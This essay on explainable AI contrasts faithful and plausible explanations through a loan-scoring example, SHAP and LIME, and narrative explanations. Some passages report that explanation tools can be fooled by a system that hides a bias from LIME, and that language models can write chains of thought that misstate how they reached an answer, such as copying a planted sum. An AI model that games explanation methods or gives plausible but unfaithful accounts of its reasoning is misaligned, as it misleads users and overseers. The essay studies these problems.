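# Explaining machine decisions: explanations that users understand and that are true to the system

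## What an explanation of a machine's decision has to do

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of computer science that studies how to give people reasons for what automated systems do. It matters most where a system helps decide something important in a person's life. Banks use such systems to assess loan applications, courts in sentencing, and doctors in diagnosis. In this field, an explanation is the evidence or reasons that accompany a system's output or describe the process behind it. An explanation has to be understandable to its readers and true of the system. Its truth is harder to check, because the person who receives the explanation usually sees nothing else of the system.

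### A refused loan

Take a lender with a very simple system. It computes a score for each applicant:

score = 2 × (income in tens of thousands) − 3 × (missed payments) − 4 (if the applicant's postcode is on a list)

The system approves anyone who scores 5 or more. One applicant earns 40,000 a year, has missed one payment and lives in a postcode on the list. She scores 8 − 3 − 4 = 1, so the system refuses her. Here are three answers a bank employee might give when she asks why, each with the score she would have had without the fact it mentions.

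| Answer | Score without that fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Your job is unstable." | 1 (the formula has no term for employment) | refusal |
| "You missed a payment." | 8 − 4 = 4 | refusal |
| "Your postcode." | 8 − 3 = 5 | approval |

The answer about her job sounds reasonable, since lenders do worry about unstable jobs, but it is false because the system never reads anything about employment. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the system reached its output. The job answer is plausible but unfaithful. It is a rationalisation, a reason that a person might have had for refusing her rather than one derived from the system's own process. Researchers often grade explanations on plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI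 criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that propose new explanation methods, in which 68 of the 181 papers that measured their results used plausibility, more than used any other criterion.

The missed payment lowered her score by 3 points, so the answer is true of her score. But it misleads her about the refusal, because with a clean record she would have scored 4 and the system would still have refused her. She could pay every bill on time for a year, apply again with the same income and address, and get the same result.

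Her postcode, by contrast, is decisive. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give an exact definition of what it takes to explain a decision in this sense. Write C for the decision system, I for the applicant's data, c for the decision she got, and I′(E) for her data after someone resets a set of inputs E to neutral values. Then E explains the decision if two conditions hold:

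- C(I′(E)) ≠ c, so that resetting the whole set changes the decision;
- C(I′(E′)) = c for every smaller set E′ inside E, so that nothing in the set is superfluous.

The postcode alone meets both conditions. The missed payment alone fails the first. Together they would bring her to 8 and get her approved, but they fail the second condition because the postcode was enough by itself.

Income can't be deleted, only replaced with another number, and the definition leaves open which number to use. With a neutral value of 50,000, she scores 3 and income doesn't explain the decision, but with 60,000 she scores 5 and income becomes decisive too. Fernández-Loría and his co-authors leave the choice to developers and people who know the field, and they doubt that one rule would suit every use.

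"Had you earned 60,000, the system would have approved you" is as true as the answer about the postcode. Both are counterfactuals, statements of what the system would have output if an input had been different. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that lenders and others give explanations in this form, and it lists three uses for them: understanding the decision, contesting it, and finding out what to change next time. The applicant can use the income figure as a target and the postcode as grounds for complaint, whether or not the law requires the lender to disclose either.

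### The four NIST principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a general set of requirements in September 2021. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, put them as follows:

- Explanation: the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
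- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The "explanation" principle is very weak on its own, because a letter in a language the applicant cannot read would satisfy it. The "meaningful" principle excludes that letter, but it still allows "Your job is unstable", a reason any applicant can follow, even if the decision did not depend on it. Phillips and colleagues state explicitly that a system can meet both principles with an explanation that does not reflect how it works. Only the "explanation accuracy" principle, which is the same thing as faithfulness, excludes such an explanation.

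Knowledge limits concern cases where the system should not give an ordinary answer. The example given is a program that identifies birds. It should report that it finds no bird when shown an apple, and that the picture is too poor to name the species when shown a blurry bird. The loan formula has no such safeguard. A newcomer to the country with no payment history would count as having zero missed payments, and the system would score that person like anyone else.

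Explanation accuracy is different from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's output is right. "Your postcode" is a faithful explanation of the refusal even if the applicant would have repaid the loan and the refusal was a mistake. The answer about her job is false of the system even if she would have defaulted and the refusal was correct. A good record of decisions is therefore no evidence that the accompanying explanations are accurate. Phillips and colleagues also note that researchers have standard ways to score decisions but were still developing ways to score explanations.

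The principles can also conflict. A full technical account may be accurate but useless to a layperson, while a short, clear one may omit most of the process. The US weather service's alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" contains almost nothing about why forecasters issued it, which is fine for its purpose. Philosophers disagree about how much an explanation can omit before it stops being faithful.

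People do not meet the standard reliably either. Phillips and colleagues review experiments on "choice blindness", in which participants misremember which option they picked and then give reasons for a choice they never made. These experiments are a good reason not to use human explanations as the model for machine explanations.

The four principles remain a convenient vocabulary, but the 2021 report sets no thresholds for satisfying them. NIST's web page for the project, *AI Research* (2020), now carries a notice that it is no longer updated. A newer international specification, which the US standards body ANSI lists as *INCITS/ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2026), describes methods for meeting the needs of different groups, from academics to end users.

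### Why a large neural network has no readable rule

Anyone who can do arithmetic can check the three answers about the loan, because they can read the formula. Phillips and colleagues call such a model self-interpretable because it is its own explanation. Small decision trees and simple regressions are also self-interpretable.

A neural network's behaviour comes instead from a great many numbers that a training procedure has adjusted, and no programmer wrote a line that subtracts 4 for a postcode. The AI company Anthropic (2025) describes the output of such a model as the result of a series of transformations spread across many artificial "neurons". If a postcode affects the result, its effect may pass through many of them. Wachter and colleagues thought it extremely challenging to convey the state of a model with millions of variables to a layperson in a form that would let them reason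 about it, and the largest models now have trillions.

Researchers have tried to recover readable mechanisms from trained networks, but two leading teams have scaled back that ambition. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's group announced that it was turning away from ambitious reverse-engineering (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's group had long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the group now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

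Cammarata is less cautious. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. He offers this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, the parts of a network are much easier to understand than most of the field believed, but someone explaining a particular refusal would still have to work out how those parts combined to produce it.

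### Traces, post-hoc explanations and chains of thought

When a system has no readable rule, an explanation can come from a trace, a record of the system's steps made as it took them. For the loan, the trace might read: income 40,000, add 8; one missed payment, subtract 3; postcode on list, subtract 4; total 1; below 5; refuse. This trace is faithful and any applicant could follow it. A complete trace of a large neural network would also be faithful, but no reader could use such an enormous list of multiplications. More selective traces, such as a log of the files a program opened, are readable, but they record what the system did, often without recording why.

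A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure, run after the decision is made. Many such procedures need no access to the system's internals, only to its outputs on chosen inputs. The widely used method LIME, for example, makes up cases similar to the one in question, collects the system's outputs on them, and fits a simple model that holds only for cases close to that one. A dishonest builder can exploit this. Phillips and colleagues describe work in which researchers made a system recognise the artificial cases and treat them differently from real ones, so that the explanation hid a bias that still affected real people. A lender could hide its use of a postcode list in the same way.

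LIME produces a feature attribution, a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. SHAP, another common method, uses a calculation from game theory. It starts with every input at a default value, replaces the defaults with the applicant's real values one at a time, and records how much each change moves the score. It then averages each input's effect over all possible orders, or over a sample of them when there are too many. The loan formula only adds and subtracts, so the order makes no difference. Relative to a clean record and an unlisted postcode, the missed payment gets −3 and the postcode −4. These numbers are correct, but the applicant cannot tell from them that removing one of the two facts would have got her the loan and removing the other would not.

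An input can receive the largest SHAP value and still have no influence on the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a system with three yes-or-no inputs, A₁, A₂ and A₃. Its score is A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, and the decision is positive when the score is 1 or more. With all three inputs present, the score is 22, and SHAP assigns 6 to A₁, 6 to A₂ and 10 to A₃. Without A₃ the score is 2, which is still above the threshold, and if A₁ and A₂ are both absent, the score is 0 with or without A₃.

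Applying SHAP to the decision instead of the score fixes this error but not the underlying problem. SHAP then gives A₁ and A₂ weights of 0.5 each whether the system needs both of them or only one, although a person who wanted to change the outcome would have to do different things in the two cases.

Attributions may also not reflect anything the system has learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that feature attribution and other methods can produce plausible-looking explanations for untrained networks, whose weights are still random. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan found activity that seemed to track human emotions in photographs.

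Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can also write their own accounts of how they reach an answer. A chain of thought is the working a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a typical model writes out Pythagoras's theorem, finds that the third side is 13 cm, adds the three lengths and answers 30 cm. These written steps are also output from the network, and although they look like a trace, the computation that produced each one may have differed from what it describes.

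Sometimes a model's chain of thought is visibly not a full account of how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model works out the third side of a triangle as 16, then a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" without comment and gets the perimeter right. A reader who followed the written steps would have reached a different answer, so the 13 must have come from something outside them. Chains of thought may also be getting less complete. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model from November 2026, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Yet in a sample of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, which Barez and colleagues sorted with the help of a language model, 217 rested a central claim on the chain of thought being a true account.

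### What different kinds of evidence can test

Most evidence about explanations concerns either understanding or faithfulness, but not both. Conceptual arguments can establish that a convincing account and a faithful one may differ, but not how often they do. Systems built to narrate their own steps are evidence that an account can come straight from a trace, though they don't show whether readers understand it. Experiments with people can measure understanding, for instance by having readers predict the system's output on a new case, and can also measure how far readers go along with the system afterwards. Asking people only whether an explanation seems right measures plausibility, not faithfulness, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who could judge faithfulness for themselves would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers have to test faithfulness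 on the system itself, by changing an input to see whether the output and the stated reason change together, or by comparing the account with the model's internal activity or a log of its actions. Tests that involve both a reader and a system can address both requirements at once. A court case measures neither, but it shows what a judge will accept as an explanation when a refused customer demands one.

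## Conceptual arguments: why convincing and faithful explanations come apart

A bank that uses one program to decide on loans could train a second to write the refusal letters, using letters that loan officers wrote about past refusals. The new letters would sound right because they would imitate the officers' letters, but nothing in the training would connect a letter to the calculation behind the refusal. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* uses this kind of generator to show that an explanation can be plausible without any guarantee that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about cases like a courtroom, where a judge reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the program's real reasoning. An unconvincing explanation would probably do less harm, because the judge would be more likely to ignore it.

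### Why readers cannot measure faithfulness

Readers can't judge faithfulness directly, so researchers have tried indirect measures. Some studies compare the model's explanation with explanations people wrote for the same cases. But people explain why they would have given the answer, and the model may have reached it another way. The comparison is even less useful when the model is wrong, because a faithful explanation of a mistake may look nothing like a good human reason.

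Others check whether people make better decisions when they have the explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* offers a counterexample, an imaginary system that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the case is extreme. A real system could rarely detect its own errors so exactly. But even a small correlation between sensible-looking explanations and right answers will improve users' results in the same way.

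### Three assumptions behind the tests

The remaining option is to test the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed definition of faithfulness behind these tests, but they found three assumptions that the tests rely on. They left checking these assumptions to later work, but none of the three holds in general.

The "model assumption" is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Researchers who accept it can refute an explanation method by finding two models with identical outputs but different explanations. They can also score a simple explanatory model by its fidelity, which is how often it reproduces the original's outputs. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin considers a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history but doesn't use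 race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so an explanatory model that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. It would have high fidelity but give a false reason. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts. ProPublica fitted its own linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS is secret, so Rudin can't show that it doesn't use race, only that ProPublica's method could not settle whether it does.

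According to the "prediction assumption", a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under a test based on this assumption, a method fails if it gives different explanations for two nearly identical cases with the same outcome. The loan formula from the previous section is a counterexample. The refused applicant earned 40,000, and an unlisted postcode would have been enough to get her approved. An otherwise identical applicant who earned 39,000 would score only 4.8 with an unlisted postcode, short of the required 5, and would also need a clean payment record. The system refuses both applicants, but the correct explanation is the postcode for the first and the postcode plus the missed payment for the second. A method that gave these two correct explanations would therefore fail the test.

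The "linearity assumption" is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Many tests of feature attributions depend on it. In an erasure test, for example, researchers delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and check that the output changes, or delete the lowest-ranked words and check that it doesn't. The assumption often fails for language. "Disappointed" counts against a film, but "not disappointed" doesn't, so no single score for the word can be right in both cases. Jacovi and Goldberg say they do not necessarily endorse the assumption.

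Jacovi and Goldberg still see value in testing whether explanations are faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a researcher who looks hard enough will find those inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and think the field should stop publishing one refutation after another. Instead, they want researchers to measure how faithful a method is on a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but useless for question answering. They leave developing such a measure as a challenge to the field.

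Rudin's paper gives a good reason to be careful with such scores. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a person who can't tell when it is wrong has little reason to trust it for any given decision. A refused applicant learns little about her own explanation from an average over all the bank's customers. A score for applicants very similar to her would be more useful, if someone had checked enough of them.

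### What user ratings reward

In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) warned of the risks of letting users choose the best explanations. Herman distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which match it less closely in order to suit the reader. People understand and trust a model more readily when it fits their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, they can rate an explanation that shares the error higher than one that corrects it.

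Publication makes this worse, because methods with high ratings get into print and other researchers copy them, so the field may drift towards persuasion without anyone intending it. Herman's argument depends on whether readers' expectations predict their ratings. *Sensible AI* (2022) gives a reason to think they do, drawing on the organisational theorist Karl Weick. In his account, people trying to make sense of a situation want a coherent, memorable story, and they assess its accuracy only after acting on it.

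Herman's main remedy is to build an explanation in two steps. For example, researchers might first fit a 40-level decision tree to a model and score it only on how closely it matches the model. They would then cut the tree to 10 levels so that a person could read it. Comparing the two trees would show how much accuracy the shorter one had lost.

People's preferences shape the explanations that chatbots give. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes the plausibility of language models' explanations partly to the huge amount of human writing they learn from and partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this kind of training, people compare answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds they prefer. These people see the text but not the model's computation, so they can reward an explanation for sounding right but not for being true of the model.

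Plausibility is a poor target even if the only goal is useful explanations. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* gives the example of a program that tells bees from flies. The program labels a photograph "bee", and its explanation highlights a flower, with a caption saying so. The explanation is implausible because people don't identify bees by flowers. But it is very informative, because the reader now knows that the program may mislabel flies on flowers as bees.

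The same paper proves that if plausibility has no connection with whether the system is right, a person working with the system cannot be more accurate than the better of the two alone. A simple version shows why. Suppose the person accepts a share t of the system's answers, at the same rate whether they are right or wrong, and decides the remaining cases with their usual accuracy. Then

team accuracy = t × (system's accuracy) + (1 − t) × (person's accuracy)

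If a person accepts a system's right and wrong answers at the same rate and answers the remaining questions themselves, the team's accuracy is a weighted average of the system's accuracy and the person's, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. For example, if the system is right 90% of the time and the person 80%, the team can reach at most 90%, when the person accepts everything. But if convincing explanations mostly accompany right answers, so that the person accepts 95% of the right answers and only 40% of the wrong ones, the team's accuracy rises to about 94%.

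The paper therefore recommends explanations that are more plausible when the answer is correct. That would make them more useful, but it would not make them faithful. The imaginary system that highlights content words when it is right and punctuation when it is wrong meets this recommendation. The paper avoids the problem by assuming that the explanations are already reasonably truthful, which still has to be checked separately.

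### How much an explanation can leave out

Rudin argues that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched everything the model computes would be the model, and nobody would need the original. For high-stakes decisions she wants models that people can read from the start, and she denies that they have to be less accurate. She reports that a three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person.

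In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, the philosopher John Zerilli says he thinks Rudin asks for too much. He imagines a city council that bans tall buildings. To explain the ban, the council could scan its members' brains at key moments before the vote, but it would be much easier and more useful to say that it wants to protect local recreation areas and believes the ban will do so. People ordinarily explain decisions by citing beliefs and desires, and Zerilli argues that a machine's decisions can often be explained in the same way. In many cases, he says, people can judge whether a decision was justified if the explanation is short and lets them predict the system's outputs much better than chance. He also sees no general reason to hold a machine to a stricter standard than the official it replaces.

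His best example is a network that used snow in the picture to tell wolves from huskies. "It believes that snow indicates a wolf" is a very crude description of a neural network, but it lets anyone see that the classification is unjustified. The example works, though, because the network did use the snow.

The race example is harder for Zerilli. He accepts that citing race would be "in some measure misleading" if the model never read it, but he thinks the explanation would still be valuable as long as it predicted the scores, because it would reflect a real social pattern. Rudin would call it a summary of the predictions. It would help a researcher who studies how the scores fall on different groups. It would not help a defendant challenge his own score, because changing the race in his file would not affect it. He would need to know about inputs the model did use, such as his criminal record,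 where correcting a false entry could change the score.

Zerilli says that to know why someone acted, we need to know that the reasons given were in fact operative. He tests this by asking whether those reasons would predict the same outcome if events were replayed. But if race and criminal record occurred together the first time, they will occur together in the replay, so both pass the test. To tell which one was operative, we have to change one and hold the other fixed. Predicting ordinary cases is therefore too weak a test, and Zerilli's account would be stronger if it also required correct predictions about altered cases.

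He also assumes that the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives. This is reasonable for the networks he writes about, which classify or score, but much less safe for language models that write their own explanations.

Rudin is right that a simplified explanation differs from the model, but that alone does not make it deceptive. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies to her that scientists routinely distort things on purpose. A physics teacher who ignores air resistance, for example, is not lying to the class. For Sullivan, the problem is to distinguish such idealisations from deceptive explanations. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) suggests giving up completeness, but not fidelity, for the sake of the reader. Barez and colleagues give a more exact definition, in which a faithful explanation can skip most of the computation but must identify every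 causally important factor and correctly describe how those factors work together.

They illustrate this with the triangle whose sides are 5, 12 and 13 cm. If the question also contains a planted line stating that the three lengths add up to 32, a model might copy the 32 and present it as the result of its own addition. Its working can safely leave out how the network multiplies numbers, but if it leaves out the planted line, the reader will think that the addition produced the answer and that deleting the line would make no difference. This suggests a rough test, which is that an omission becomes a misdescription when a reader who relies on the explanation would be wrong about which changes to the input would change the output.

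By this test, even an explanation containing only true statements can misdescribe a decision. In a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) examine systems in which a selector picks some words from a text and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers had generally accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor receives nothing else.

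In the paper's example, a reviewer found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was disappointed only by how short it was. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with bad reviews, and also to highlight the kind of words that people highlight. People avoid giving a country's name as a reason, so the selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes only the word "disappointed" to the predictor, which then answers "negative". The predictor did rely on that word alone, but the system would have called the review positive if the film had been about Hawaii.

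The example is invented, but Jacovi and Goldberg also looked for hidden signals in real systems of this type. They trained a separate classifier to guess a system's decision from the positions of the highlighted words, without seeing the words. On news articles in four categories, it guessed correctly between 35% and 42% of the time for three systems, compared with 25% by chance. On some other datasets it barely beat chance. The result shows that the positions contained information the predictors could have used, but it doesn't prove that they used it.

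Their solution is to reverse the order. The system first makes its decision from the full text, then looks for words that would lead it to the same decision on their own. These highlighted words count only as evidence that supports the decision, and a reader has no reason to think they were all the system considered.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Zerilli and Rudin partly answer different questions. Zerilli asks what people need to judge whether a decision was justified, and Rudin asks what the model computed. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) builds a framework on this distinction. In it, an explanation describes to the recipient what happened in the process that led to the decision, while a justification gives reasons that the recipient could accept as legitimate.

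In their loan example, the bank explains a refusal by saying the applicant's income is too low to cover the instalments safely. It justifies the refusal by saying its income threshold protects people from debts they cannot afford. The applicant may believe the explanation and still think the threshold is unfair.

This happens on a large scale in French university admissions, which run through a national platform called Parcoursup. The ministry can describe the matching algorithm correctly and point out that it is legal. Rejected applicants mostly don't dispute either point, but they believe that good students deserve a place on the course they chose, and describing the algorithm doesn't address that belief. University staff who receive 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons in a short period often send standard replies, which satisfy hardly anyone.

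A justification can also succeed without accurately describing how the decision was made. Tajouri and colleagues allow it to cite a norm that played no part in the system's design, as long as the outcome complies with that norm. For example, a loan refusal can comply with a fair lending rule even if nobody had the rule in mind, and a court might reasonably care more about that compliance than about how the decision was made.

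But the same freedom can be abused. They describe a company whose software rejects job applicants from outside a wealthy neighbourhood. The company says it hires locally to support the community, but its real aim may be to keep out poorer or ethnically different candidates. Someone who hears only the justification has little reason to object. To find out whether it is honest, they need to know what the software does and why the company chose it. So even someone who cares only about justification will sometimes need a faithful explanation.

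### Whether the reader's purpose decides

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to ask for a good explanation without saying what it is for. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, point out that a cheetah's speed has several correct explanations. A physiologist might describe its muscles, an ecologist the fast prey it hunts, and an evolutionary biologist its ancestry. Which explanation is best depends on who is asking and why. They therefore define a system as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give those people the information they need to draw the inferences their purpose requires. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) calls the idea of a purpose-free explanation the most important misconception in the field.

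This view explains why the loan applicant, the bank's auditor and the programmer should get different answers, and why a perfectly faithful answer can be a bad one. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fake-review detection, describes a dilemma between faithful rationales that nobody can use and friendly stories only weakly connected to what the model did. It criticises the idea that an explanation is good simply because it corresponds to the model's internal causes.

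A reader's purpose can select among true explanations, as with the cheetah's three, but it can't make a false explanation true. If the system never read anything about employment, no purpose would make it true that the bank refused the applicant over her unstable job. Nyrup and Robinson allow for this. They say that people can use explanations to mislead, but that such uses are parasitic on the normal one, as lying is parasitic on honest assertion. In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, a later version of the framework, Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) also keep a role for faithfulness. They argue that the quality of an explanation depends "not only" on technical properties such as faithfulness but also on people's goals, tools and contexts.

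Idealisation complicates the reply a little, because a false statement can be good enough for some purposes. The race-based rule might help a researcher who wants a rough forecast of the scores. But it is still a false account of the computation, and it would mislead the defendant if he acted on it. Anyone who passes on such an approximation should say which uses it is good for.

None of these arguments can show how often convincing explanations are false. The bank's letter-writing program might give the true reason in 99 letters out of 100 if the officers' usual reasons matched the formula, or in only half of them if decisions depended mostly on the postcode list. The letters would be equally convincing in either case. To measure how often they are false, someone would have to change the applicants' details, run the system again, and count how often the stated reason was the true one.

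## The proposal that an explainable machine can narrate its task

The bank's letter-writing program took no part in the decisions it wrote about. An obvious alternative is for the machine that made the decision to explain it. Under this proposal, a machine is explainable if it can describe the task it performed in terms its user understands. The lender's system would do this by telling the refused applicant something like this: "You got 8 points for your income. You lost 3 for a missed payment and 4 for your postcode, which left you with 1, and you needed 5. With an unlisted postcode you would have passed."

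### Where the proposal comes from

Nobody seems to have stated the proposal in quite this form. It combines ideas from several authors, each of whom claimed something narrower.

Riedl (2016) proposes in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* that any process or procedure can be told as a narrative, so an AI system can narrate how it came to a conclusion or why it acted. The narrative can also include what would have happened in other circumstances. He hypothesises that non-experts will follow such explanations more easily because the human mind is tuned for narrative. The proposal takes up one paragraph of a position paper mostly about teaching computers to tell and understand stories, and he reports no experiment to support it. He doesn't say that a machine must narrate to be explainable.

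Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, come closest to stating the proposal. They propose that a machine that plans and acts over a long period should record its decisions as it makes them, produce summary reports in terms people understand, and answer questions about particular choices. Their example is a military robot that returns from a mission, reports what it did and takes questions from its supervisor. It should be able to list the alternatives it considered, identify where events departed from its plan, and discuss what it would have done in other situations. They write of reports rather than narration. They also limit the idea to agents that pursue goals, which excludes a scoring formula. A later book, *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice*, keeps the definition and separates it from work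 on making learned models readable.

Soon after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, Gilpin gave a talk, *Software Governance and Automobiles*, in which she called for machines that can tell a coherent story of what they did. Her group was building such stories from simulated logs of a car's internal network, tracking which events depended on which.

In *The difference between Explainable and Explaining*, Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2019) make the reader the narrator. They define an explanation as a path through an "explanatory space" that holds the data, the rules and the sources of the rules. In their example, an automated system rejects a father's request to remove his 14-year-old son's WhatsApp account. The EU's data protection law sets the age of consent for such services at 16 but lets countries lower it, and Italy has chosen 14. The father might start with the rule and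 then look up why the Italian age overrides the European one, while a lawyer would probably take a different path.

Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021), in *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining*, compare a complete explanation to footage from a security camera outside a bank. An investigator may need only three seconds out of hundreds of hours. Which three seconds depends on the purpose of the investigation, and nobody can programme that into the camera in advance.

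On this view, making a system explainable means putting the right information into the space, and explaining happens when somebody goes through it. A machine could therefore be explainable before anyone had narrated anything. The 2019 paper also treats the reader's satisfaction as the only reasonable measure of success, which would be a poor safeguard against a false story. Giulio is protected by the paper's separate requirement that the space include the actual data and rules behind his case.

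### What makes an account a narration

In her talk, Gilpin gives an example from her own life. Her car overheated on the drive to university with her mother, and when they pulled over they found a flat tyre and liquid running out of the car. That account is a description. The narration connects the same facts by their causes. Maintenance work the week before had left the antifreeze cap loose, so the pressure in the cooling system fell, and very hot liquid escaped and melted the tyre.

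A narration is also about particular events. Sovrano and his co-authors follow the education researcher Stephen Norris and his colleagues, who hold that the most important elements of a narrative are particular events, particular actors and the passage of time. By that standard, "the system gave you 1 point and refused you" is a very short narration, while "the system refuses anyone who scores below 5" is a rule.

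A narrative needs more than events in the right order to explain an outcome. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote that reciting just any earlier occurrences may explain nothing, and that "the narrative must involve events that are causally relevant" to the outcome. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), a survey, cites a similar warning from researchers in automated planning that putting a plan into ordinary language is usually not the same as explaining it.

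Under a counterfactual definition, an event is causally relevant if the outcome would have been different without it. By this definition, "you missed a payment, and the system refused you" is true and in chronological order but fails Salmon's condition, because the system would have refused you anyway.

Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, quote Salmon's condition and try to measure how far a text is a narration. They look for four properties: continuous structure, cause-effect mechanisms, fluency and a varied vocabulary. From these they build seven metrics, most of which use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the words of a text. The simplest test of continuity is to shuffle the sentences:

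continuous structure = (perplexity when shuffled − perplexity in order) ÷ perplexity in order

Shuffling should disrupt a story more than a list. In one example, shuffling raises the value for a narrative about a credit applicant from 15.10 to 22.89, which gives a score of 0.52. For a plain list of the same feature attributions, the value rises from 4.65 to 6.49, which gives a score of 0.40. The metric for causes depends on how often the text uses phrases from a list of 19, such as "as a result" and "due to".

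Cedro and Martens then compared seven methods of turning attributions into text. Two filled in fixed templates, and the other five had a language model write the text. They used 30 cases from each of six datasets, which covered criminal reoffending, credit, strokes, diabetes, football matches and students' results. For each dataset they trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, and calculated SHAP values for its predictions. XAIstories, which prompts the language model to write a narrative, and a variant of it ranked highest on average.

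The ranking partly reflects how the methods were compared. Most of the metrics can only score texts of several sentences, and a method without a score tied for last place. One template method only splits the other's single long sentence into shorter ones, yet the two differ significantly on two of the seven metrics. No two methods differed significantly on the metric for causes, the closest to Salmon's condition, but with only six datasets the test could detect only large differences.

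None of the seven metrics measures faithfulness. They take only the text as input, so a story would get the same score whatever the random forest had done. Salmon's condition is about whether events were causes, and counting the phrase "as a result" can't establish that.

The metrics can't reliably detect nonsense either. To show the weakness of older measures, Cedro and Martens wrote an empty text with sentences such as "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". They don't report its scores on their own seven metrics, but the fluency score can be calculated from figures they give. Fluency is the squared share of distinct word pairs divided by the logarithm of perplexity. The empty text scores 0.94² ÷ ln 17.37 = 0.31, the same as the genuine narrative.

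Some of the texts in the comparison also misstate the attributions they were meant to describe. One applicant is 22, rents her home and wants to borrow 3,632 euros, and the random forest rates her a good risk. Her SHAP values are +0.13 for the amount, −0.12 for her age and −0.04 for renting. In the narrative that Cedro and Martens offer as a model for a nearly identical case, positive values push towards "bad risk" and negative values towards "good risk". The XAIstories narrative reverses these directions, so the large amount "may signal confidence in repayment ability" and her youth is a possible worry that other factors outweighed. In another method's story, her age lowers the risk and her renting raises it, which is wrong under either sign convention because both values are negative.

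Cedro and Martens don't claim that their metrics catch such errors. They point to a separate framework that compares a story with the SHAP values behind it. That comparison would catch them, but a story that matched the SHAP values would still have all of SHAP's limitations.

### Three readings of the proposal

The phrase "can give an account" does not specify where the account must come from. Suppose the lender's system turns the false answer about her job into a story: "Your income was good, but you have changed jobs several times, so your employment looked unstable and the system refused you."

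If the machine only has to produce some narration, this one is good enough, because it has events, an order and a cause. But a bank could get similar stories by connecting a chatbot to any system, so on this reading almost every machine is explainable and the proposal has no content.

Requiring that users understand the narration doesn't help, because the applicant understands this false one perfectly well. She can infer from it that she should stay in one job for a while and apply again. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) quotes a similar definition, in which an explainable AI produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear to a given audience. One could argue that a false story doesn't make anything clear, but the definition doesn't explicitly require the details or reasons to be true.

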